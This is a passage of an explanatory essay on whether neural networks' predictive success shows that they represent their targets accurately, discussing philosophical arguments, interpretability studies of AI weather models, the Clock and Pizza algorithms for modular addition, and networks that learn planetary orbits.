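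Representation also seems to require somebody's intentions. A portrait resembles its sitter, but the sitter resembles the portrait just as much, and each resembles many other things. Ronald Giere argued that scientists' intentions determine which similarities count and which thing represents the other. The reply is that *aboutness* is enough to determine this and need not come from intentions. According to the leading naturalistic theories of mind, a brain state can be about something because of its causes, structure or function, without the person intending anything. If so, a network's activations could be about something in the same way. To explain why the network succeeds in its environment, we need to know what its activations stand for as well as how one is calculated from another.

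Finally, the argument can apply to a network even though nobody can point to a theory inside it, because scientists don't predict from a theory alone either. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the existence of Neptune. He needed Newton's law of gravitation, but also observations, estimated masses, idealised planets and mathematical approximations. He also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that is far from true in general. His success is evidence that everything he used was fairly accurate as a whole, not that each part was. The corresponding claim about a network is that everything it uses to turn inputs into outputs is fairly accurate as a whole.

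With these changes, the argument has the same form as before. Let A mean that a system accurately represents its target, and S that it succeeds. Among AI systems with a known frequency of success, P(S | A) is high and P(S | not A) is low, so P(A | S) is high.

A rival explanation is that a network predicts well because training selected it for doing so. Bas van Fraassen gave a similar explanation for the success of scientific theories, that only successful ones survive. Defenders of the argument answer that selection explains why we *have* a successful system but not why that system succeeds. In a comparison they borrow from Jarrett Leplin, the tough qualifying rounds at Wimbledon explain why the finalists are great players, but a particular finalist is great because of qualities such as her technique and fitness. Likewise, if a network identical to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,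 had appeared on a server without being trained, it would predict just as well, and its present state would have to explain why.

This reply is right to look for the explanation of success in the network's present state, but it fits poorly with one of the theories of aboutness above. Theories based on function usually derive a state's content from what evolution or learning shaped it to do. On those theories, a network with no such history would represent nothing, however well it predicted. The present state that explains the success may also represent the target inaccurately, as when a network relies on a shortcut.

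The defenders claim only that the standard argument and its AI version are either both sound or both unsound, so someone who finds the conclusion about AI absurd could reject both. Even if the AI version is sound, it does not show *how* a network represents its target, so researchers would still have to extract the hypothesis.

### Whether networks represent anything

Boge, one of the sceptics whom Kieval discusses in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects to the word "representation" itself. He regards models as devices that conscious agents use to learn about the world, and he doubts that networks are such agents. He concludes that a network's internal model is "literally nowhere", and that talk of one is a metaphor, unless scientists have deliberately built a model into the network. Boge accepts that people may arrive at useful new models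 by interpreting a network, but he attributes those models to the people rather than the network.

This dispute is partly about words, since a state could match the weather closely whether or not it counts as a model of the weather. But the words can mislead researchers. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes representation as a relation, in which a model stands for a target, from the functional sense in which people call a pattern of activations a representation. It warns that many interpretability methods assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established, so their results are hard to falsify and may well be spurious.

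Emily Sullivan (2023) argues that networks can represent their targets in much the same way as highly idealised toy models do. Physicists, for example, learn about real gases from a model that treats molecules as tiny elastic balls, although real molecules are not. On her view, as Kieval summarises it, whether a model represents its target depends on how scientists interpret and use it in context, and the model does not need to resemble the target closely.

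Kieval thinks this comparison overlooks how people use toy models. A physicist identifies the model's parts, decides that the balls stand for molecules and their speed for temperature, and reasons from the balls to the molecules. Someone who uses a deep network usually just reads off the output. Kieval draws on an account by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) of what a community must do before it can use a model to justify conclusions about a target. Its members must be able to derive a result from the model, interpret the model's elements, show that this interpretation bears on their question, justify their measurements, and find no facts that defeat the conclusion. Generic deep networks fail the interpretation requirement. A philosopher could drop this requirement, but then almost any inference from one thing to another would count as using a representation.

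Kieval's solution is to allow representation where background theory constrains a network's architecture, the way its components fit together. AlphaFold's designers, for instance, required the estimated distances between amino acids to respect the triangle inequality, as distances in space must. Constraints like this limit what the network can learn. They give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that its internal states track real structure, and a stronger reason than a generic network with equally good predictions would. He calls this "indirect characterisation" because the designers still don't know what the individual internal states stand for.

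His requirements concern what scientists can do with a network, while the no miracles argument concerns what the network contains. In terms of the four questions, he shows that people often cannot grasp a network's content, but this leaves open whether the network has accurate content. The reader in our exclusive-or example gave h₂ a meaning only after the network was trained, and could then reason with it. Kieval replies that probes and interventions explain the network first and the target only indirectly. That is a good reason to ask about accuracy separately, but not a reason to expect every attempt to learn about the target this way to fail.

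Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made of computations over learned representations. To recover it, they require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations layer by layer, because two procedures can give the same outputs by different routes. They acknowledge that the enterprise rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They also admit that some networks may only have memorised answers or collected faulty rules of thumb.

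Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, seeks a middle position by proposing a sense of "understanding" that does not require a conscious mind. A system understands a property of its target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable "bridge principles" connect this model to the target, and if the system can predict reliably as a result. In a weather network, the bridge principles would include a rule specifying which number represents the air pressure over Paris. Such understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises has none.

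Freeborn argues that deep networks often do understand in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured". In one example, he trained a network with 697 parameters to reproduce a smooth surface with a peak and a crater, defined by a short formula with two cosines and two exponentials. The network approximates the surface by joining many flat pieces, because its activation function, max(0, …), can only produce straight segments and kinks. With enough pieces, the approximation can be very accurate without containing anything that corresponds to a cosine.

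His follow-up, *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), explains why patchworks are the default. Networks can fit data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork with something more unified. Unification typically requires conditions that strongly favour simpler solutions.

If Freeborn is right, the no miracles argument could be sound even if we can't learn new science from trained networks. Its conclusion is only that a network's hidden hypotheses are accurate overall, and a patchwork of hypotheses can be accurate overall even if none of them is worth recovering individually. For example, a network could forecast a planet's orbit accurately without having found Newton's law.

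### Quasi-representations and the charge of triviality

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel avoid the dispute about aboutness by making a weaker claim. They now argue that predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, which have everything a representation needs except aboutness. A stone could happen to have exactly the shape of an island's coastline, though nobody made it as a map. It wouldn't be about the island, but a sailor could steer by it, and the match between the two shapes would explain why she reached the harbour.

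Every accurate representation also meets this weaker condition, so the new conclusion is at least as probable as the old one. Boge could accept it, since it does not require the network to use a model as an agent would. It also avoids the problem of the network that suddenly comes into existence, because matching does not depend on history, and a stone can match a coastline however the stone was formed. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel add that even anti-realists can accept quasi-representations, because they can describe quasi-representations in terms that assume very little.

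But a claim this weak may be trivial. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel address this objection, along with the related complaint that the notion is underspecified. If a network gives correct answers, its outputs match the target, so something in the network matches the target. A huge table listing every input with its correct answer would pass the same test. If the claim requires nothing more, it follows from the definition of success and gives scientists no reason to search the hidden layers.

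One way to give the claim content is to specify what kind of match counts. Pizzochero and Ratti suggest that quasi-representations are close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "real patterns". Dennett imagined pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if it shows five evenly spaced bars, a shorter description will do. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list. The huge table contains no such description, and neither does a network that has memorised random labels, so by this standard the claim can be false. It is still weak, because the network may have found a pattern in something other than the intended target.

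### Whether success in new cases is really new

Pizzochero and Ratti use this last point against the argument. Philosophers of science distinguish *prediction* from *accommodation*. Einstein did not build general relativity to fit the bending of starlight by the Sun, so the theory's agreement with later observations of the effect was impressive. The agreement would have counted for less if he had adjusted the theory to produce it. Engineers call every output of a network a prediction, but training adjusts the network to fit data.

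Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using tissue slides from one Dutch hospital. The chance that the network scored a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one was 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently. Success at the first hospital could depend on patterns in its staining as well as in the tumours. New images from there contain the same patterns as the training images, so Pizzochero and Ratti count correct answers on them as pure accommodation. They count correct answers on the second hospital's images as only partly accommodation.

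They also measured how much each image from the second hospital differed from the training images. Their score is the average distance between the network's activations for that image and those for the most similar training images, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). When they used the ten most similar training images, the median score was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones, so the network did best on images close to its training data. They found similarly low scores for correct answers when they tested ESM-2, a protein language model with 650 million parameters, on proteins added to a database about five years after its training data ended.

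They conclude that defenders of the no miracles argument face a dilemma. If success means strictly novel prediction, networks almost never achieve it. If correct answers under changed conditions count as success, most of that success is accommodation, which training explains without a miracle.

The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they measure similarity in the network's own hidden activations. Suppose the counting network for exclusive-or had somehow reached its parameters without being trained on the input (1, 0). It gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same hidden activations, so (1, 0) would score 0, which is pure accommodation. Yet the network would have handled the new input correctly because it had found the right rule, that only how many switches are on matters. A network with an accurate hypothesis should represent new cases much like the ones it was trained on,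 so a low score can't show whether its hypothesis is accurate.

Some successes also look like predictions in the ordinary sense. Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) trained a simple language network on scientific papers and used it to rank materials that might convert heat into electricity. When they used only papers from before a given date, about 20% to 45% of the top 50 candidates appeared in later research, over periods of 3 to 18 years. Pizzochero and Ratti could answer that these later discoveries followed patterns already present in the older papers, but much human science does too. In the case of general relativity, they reply that principles independent of the data also constrained Einstein, which makes the difference one of degree.

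In practice, the two sides agree on how to test a network. Pizzochero and Ratti accept that correct answers at the second hospital are evidence that the network found something about tumours, because a network that depended on the first hospital's stains would have done worse. In the earlier formula, the argument depends on the success rate of inaccurate systems. A change of conditions lowers that rate, so success in new conditions is much stronger evidence of accuracy than success in familiar ones.

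### GraphCast and the physics of the atmosphere

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel illustrate quasi-representations with GraphCast, a global weather model developed by Google DeepMind and Google Research. Traditional forecasting programs solve physical equations for air, heat and moisture. GraphCast has no such equations. Its network of about 37 million parameters takes in the state of the atmosphere at more than a million points on the globe and outputs the state six hours later. Feeding each output back in produces a forecast for the following days. According to Google, GraphCast outperformed HRES on more than 90% of the variables tested. HRES, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is the leading conventional forecast of this type.

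It would be surprising if a system could do this without containing anything that matches the atmosphere. To find out what matches, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined GraphCast's internals with a sparse autoencoder. They found features that corresponded to large-scale rain patterns, particular regions and the daily cycle. Others followed the yearly growth and retreat of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no data on sea ice and does not predict it, but ice affects the air above it, so a match with sea ice would be more than a match between correct outputs and their target. This is still only evidence that the model represents sea ice, because a feature with a yearly rhythm might follow the calendar more than the ice. For tropical cyclones, they also altered the relevant feature, and the hurricanes in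 the forecast changed in physically consistent ways.

Some of GraphCast's physics may come from the equations of a conventional physical model, because it learned from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with such a model. GraphDOP, an experimental network at ECMWF, learned from meteorological observations alone. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Nature*, report evidence that it nevertheless formed a single internal picture of the Earth system, common to different types of observation. They also found that it represents characteristics of the observing instruments. Pizzochero and Ratti worry about this mixture, in which one network contains patterns of both the target and the measuring apparatus.

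Other researchers, at LMU Munich, studied how a forecast takes shape from layer to layer. They bypassed all the middle layers of an AI weather model, leaving only the parts that encode the input and decode the output. The model still produced a plausible six-hour change in the pressure pattern, with sensible movement along the large waves of the Southern Hemisphere, and each additional layer added detail. Craig describes a similar progression from large to small scales in three versions of GraphCast, and has compared GraphCast's internal representations with those of another weather model, Aurora. Preliminary results suggest that the two partly agree. If independent networks converged on the same internal structure, that would be some evidence that the structure comes from the atmosphere, although models that learn from similar data may also share errors in that data.

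A more direct test is to give a model a situation unlike any in its training data and see whether it responds as physics requires. Hakim and Masanam did this in 2024 with Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. They started from an average state of the atmosphere and added single disturbances, as in classic experiments with physical models. A steady source of heat in the tropics sent out planetary waves towards higher latitudes. When they changed only the pressure field, the winds adjusted to balance it within hours. A strong enough low-pressure area grew into an Atlantic hurricane, but not when they removed the moisture from the air. The training data contained little similar weather for the model to reproduce, so these responses are good evidence that it had learned relations between heat, pressure, wind and moisture.

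Other tests show where a model's physics is wrong. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* examines GenCast, a Google model that produces many alternative forecasts, by splitting its winds into patterns of different sizes. GenCast did well on the large patterns that make up highs and lows, but at the smallest scales the energy of its winds drifted upwards over a ten-day forecast when it should have drifted downwards. Forecasts can still score well despite this error, because the usual measures of accuracy depend mostly on the large patterns.

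Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, and removed the strongest tropical cyclones, Categories 3 to 5, from some of the training sets. The version trained without any of these storms could not extrapolate from weaker ones to forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately. Versions trained without them in only one ocean basin showed some skill at forecasting them there, so they had carried over what they learned from storms elsewhere.

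All the versions predicted global weather about equally well overall. Anyone judging them by that measure would have equal reason to credit each with an accurate representation of the atmosphere, including the one that got the most dangerous storms wrong.

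## Modular addition: an algorithm read out of the weights

Networks trained on arithmetic are easier to check than GraphCast because people know the right answers and why they are right. Nobody has a complete and correct account of the atmosphere to compare with GraphCast's internals. The clearest case of researchers recovering an algorithm from a trained network involves modular addition, which is addition on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2.

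In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The network receives the inputs as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in them indicates that 51 comes after 50. It turns each input into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer combines the two embeddings, a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score.

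There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on new pairs, as if it had memorised a list. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

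### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that once the network generalises, it places each number on a circle and adds by rotating around it. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine these coordinates using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
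3. For each candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

With k = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37. Completing the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 150. The score is 1 when c = 37, because the cosine of zero is 1, and lower for every other candidate.

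If the arithmetic were perfect, one frequency would be enough to identify the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers 36 and 38 both score 0.998. Other frequencies have the same problem with different wrong answers. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14 positions on the circle, so eight steps cover 112 positions and end up one short of a full turn. The answers that score almost as high as 37 are then 29 and 45.

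Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores for 100 + 50, calculated from the formula with equal weight for each frequency.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
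| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The right answer is the only one to which all five frequencies give their highest score. The closest wrong candidates, 53 and 21, are tied, and the right answer's lead grows from 0.002 to about 2.4. Training converts the scores into probabilities, so it rewards a large lead, which also protects the answer against small errors in the network's arithmetic.

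In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated that, if the frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead over the others. They trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew at about that rate. They also found a few networks that used a single frequency, but only under unusual training settings.

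### Evidence from the weights

The first sign of this algorithm was a repeating pattern in the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues rewrote the embeddings as sums of waves and found that only six frequencies had a noticeable size, five of which mattered later in the network. The weights from the hidden units to the scores were almost entirely sine and cosine waves at these five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the total size left over.

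The formula also fits the 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with only five adjustable multipliers, explained 95% of their variance. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

A fit of 95% does not rule out a second mechanism in the other 5%, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the scores and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise.

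Testing the hidden layer reveals more about how the network arrives at its final scores than changing the scores themselves. The explanation predicts that the last layer uses only ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

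### How the algorithm forms

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the algorithm was already present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies. They also measured the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies, which shows how well the network can do by memory alone.

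For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric algorithm gradually took over on those pairs, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Most of the algorithm was in place by then. Over the passes up to about 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, which is the jump known as grokking.

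The main cause of grokking seems to be *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The trigonometric solution works with smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Varma and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising solution. From this, they correctly predicted a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

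This removes some of the learning opacity, but only in hindsight. The measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a network ends up with one set of frequencies rather than another, using simpler networks without attention. Training starts from random weights, so every hidden unit initially contains a little of each frequency. He and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequencies in a unit compete, and that a frequency wins if it starts out large with its input and output waves already well aligned. Its advantage then grows exponentially. Each unit's answer is biased, but the waves of units that share a frequency have evenly spread starting points, so the errors cancel when the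 network adds the units' outputs.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier studies had not fully explained why training finds waves. Waves can solve the problem, but that doesn't mean gradient descent must discover them. The paper tries to derive the waves from the training data and the first gradient steps instead of assuming them from the start.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in other small transformers they trained, which made it look like the natural solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported similar networks, trained on addition modulo 59, that gave the same answers with a different algorithm. They called the algorithm above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles.

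On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, the midpoints between 1 and 3 and between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

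The two algorithms require different operations. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which an attention layer can do. The Pizza needs only addition and absolute values, because it treats a midpoint and its opposite as the same. Two ordinary hidden units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The Pizza has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, although the sums are different. This shows up in the formula for the score, which has an extra factor:

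|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the extra factor is only 0.18 with k = 1, because 100 and 50 are nearly opposite on that circle, but it is 0.82 with k = 14. Covering pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle is therefore another reason a Pizza network needs several frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way, and it got every pair right with three circles.

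Zhong and colleagues then varied attention from constant to fully learned. Networks with little learned attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The researchers left the others for future study.

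All of these networks answered every test pair correctly, so their success alone could not show which algorithm any of them used.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only the number 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

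In their account, each frequency acts as an approximate remainder. In the table above, k = 14 hardly distinguishes 37 from 45 or 53, but k = 52 rules out both. McCracken and colleagues found this structure in transformers with either kind of attention and in plain networks, with up to four layers. The account describes what the networks have in common, but not how a particular network computes each wave. They also don't know why plain one-layer networks use every available frequency when they receive the inputs as bare symbols, but only a handful when they learn embeddings.

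In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the hidden units of one frequency together, using their values before the activation function. In supposed Clock networks as well as Pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the input pairs filled a disc, as midpoints would. This was true even of trained models released by Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

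If they are right, step 2 of the original account needs correcting. The network would add the two points and then get the products it needs from the activation function rather than from attention. The circles, the frequencies and the final scoring would stay the same. However, the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between a and b. Whether they use two algorithms or one algorithm with two settings depends partly on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to cover.

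The same algorithm can also use very different numbers of units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with many training methods. Every method that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced the Pizza. Their networks receive the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found no disc in such networks either. With a standard method, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every unit a training signal of equal strength, it used about 254. The more spread-out version was more robust when units were deleted, while the compact one adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

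Other studies have found the waves in less similar settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures and draws the answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports them in transformers that multiply modulo a prime, but they appear only when researchers put the numbers in the right order.

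That order comes from powers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, so the network can use its circles again. The embeddings form smooth waves when the numbers are in this order. Someone who only tried the order 1, 2, 3 could easily have concluded that the network had no clear structure.

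### Why the four questions are easy to answer here

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the wave structure is certainly present, and the interventions show that the network uses it. Structure can also be present but barely used, as with a sixth frequency that the embeddings contained but later layers hardly drew on. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms concerns one stage of the computation, and its outcome does not affect the evidence for the five frequencies and the final scoring.

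Arithmetic is enough to show that the algorithm is *accurate* about modular addition. The score cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches 1 only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only when c is the right answer. The trained network carries out the algorithm approximately, but researchers can check its answer for all 12,769 pairs.

People can also *grasp* the algorithm, though existing mathematics helped them a good deal. Anyone who knows trigonometry can recognise the identities, and mathematicians knew long before neural networks that modular addition works like rotation. So although nobody wrote the algorithm into the network, it was not a hidden hypothesis in the full sense, because people had already stated the mathematics. Such knowledge was essential in the work on multiplication, where researchers had to know about powers modulo a prime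 to see the pattern.

Freeborn similarly picks some of his examples from algebra and geometry because the target is well defined and it is fairly clear how the network's numbers relate to it. The modular addition network was also tiny and did a single job, yet Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to understand it. They expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits, and think researchers will need automated methods to analyse them. Even addition looks messier in language models, which have learned it alongside many other tasks.

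## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts with and without Newton's law

The modular addition network gets its answers from a correct procedure for addition, but in physics a false account can also predict well. Around the year 150, the astronomer Ptolemy described the planets as moving around a stationary Earth. In his model, each planet travels around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent. Astronomers used tables based on such models for more than a thousand years to predict where planets would appear in the sky.

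The tables worked because they combined two circular motions, a deferent and an epicycle, and a planet's motion as seen from the Earth is close to such a sum. If P is the planet's position relative to the Sun and E is the Earth's, then the planet's position relative to the Earth is P − E, and both orbits are nearly circular. One of the two circles for each planet therefore tracks the Earth's yearly motion, so the tables contained fairly accurate information about the Earth's orbit, although the astronomers who used them believed that the Earth does not move.

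The mistake showed up in a different kind of prediction, about the phases of Venus. Ptolemy's model kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, which implied that people on Earth would never see it almost fully lit. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon.

Researchers can test a neural network in a similar way, by giving it a task that differs from the one in its training. Newton's law of gravity is a convenient target because people know it and can work out what follows from it. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

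F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Two groups trained networks that predict the motion of planets and then looked for this law, with opposite results.

### A network with a place for forces

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The data run from 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps, and the team kept the last three years for testing. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are cleaner than telescope readings would be.

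Cranmer and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* and tested it on simulated systems. They trained a network in which one part represents a force, then used symbolic regression to find a short formula for that part.

Lemos and colleagues used a graph network, which works on a set of points and the links between them. Each body is a point, and a link joins every pair, which makes 465 links. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs an arrow. The graph network then computes the acceleration of body i as

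aᵢ = (sum of the arrows acting on body i) / mᵢ

where mᵢ is that body's adjustable number. Training compares these accelerations with the real ones and adjusts both the small network and the 31 numbers. The only number that stays fixed is the Sun's, which is 1 and sets the scale.

This design already contains much of Newton's mechanics. Dividing by mᵢ is his second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The arrow on one body is the opposite of the arrow on the other, which is his third law. Forces act between pairs and add up. The network receives only displacements, so the same arrangement of bodies gives the same forces anywhere in space. The team also rotated the data at random during training to make the learned forces less likely to favor any direction. The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, and how heavy each body is.

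The trained network's accelerations had an average squared relative error of about 0.2%, or a typical error of 4% or 5%. When the team chained the network's predictions together, the predicted orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months.

For the symbolic regression, the researchers took 500 examples of the force part's inputs and outputs, and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the formulas. Their software, PySR, tested more than 100 million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The best-scoring formula had the form of Newton's law, with a constant very close to the true one.

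The masses were less accurate at first, with an average error of about 9.1%. The estimates were poor for small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid, and for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force on a body is proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels out of the body's own acceleration and shows only in the motion of other bodies. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%.

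Orbits calculated from the formula stayed closer to the true ones than the forecasts of the network it came from. With the new masses, they were as accurate as orbits calculated from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The network had only approximated the inverse-square law, and the preference for short formulas removed the errors.

The network almost certainly uses the hypothesis, because its accelerations can come only from the arrows. The design also specifies which numbers stand for forces and masses, and Kieval thinks this kind of architectural constraint allows a network to represent its target. But Lemos and colleagues could specify this only because Newton had already worked out that forces and masses were the right things to look for. They acknowledge that the result depended on *inductive biases*, assumptions that steer a learner towards some solutions rather than others.

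### A transformer with no place for forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left out almost all of these assumptions. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, each representing a range of values, much as a language model receives words.

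Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. For forecasts one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe* to find out whether the transformer had also learned Newtonian mechanics. It uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on a new task, whereas the probes described earlier read a quantity from a network's activations. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other case, so a network's answers in those other cases reveal its assumptions.

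In a simple example, a marker moves along a line of five positions. The marker starts at position 1, so "right, right, left" and "right" both take it to position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. A network that keeps track of the marker should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place.

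Their transformer scored 0.48 on this, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. It confused positions 2, 3 and 4 with each other more than it confused positions that allow different moves. The marker can move both ways from all three, so a model that confuses them can still name a legal move.

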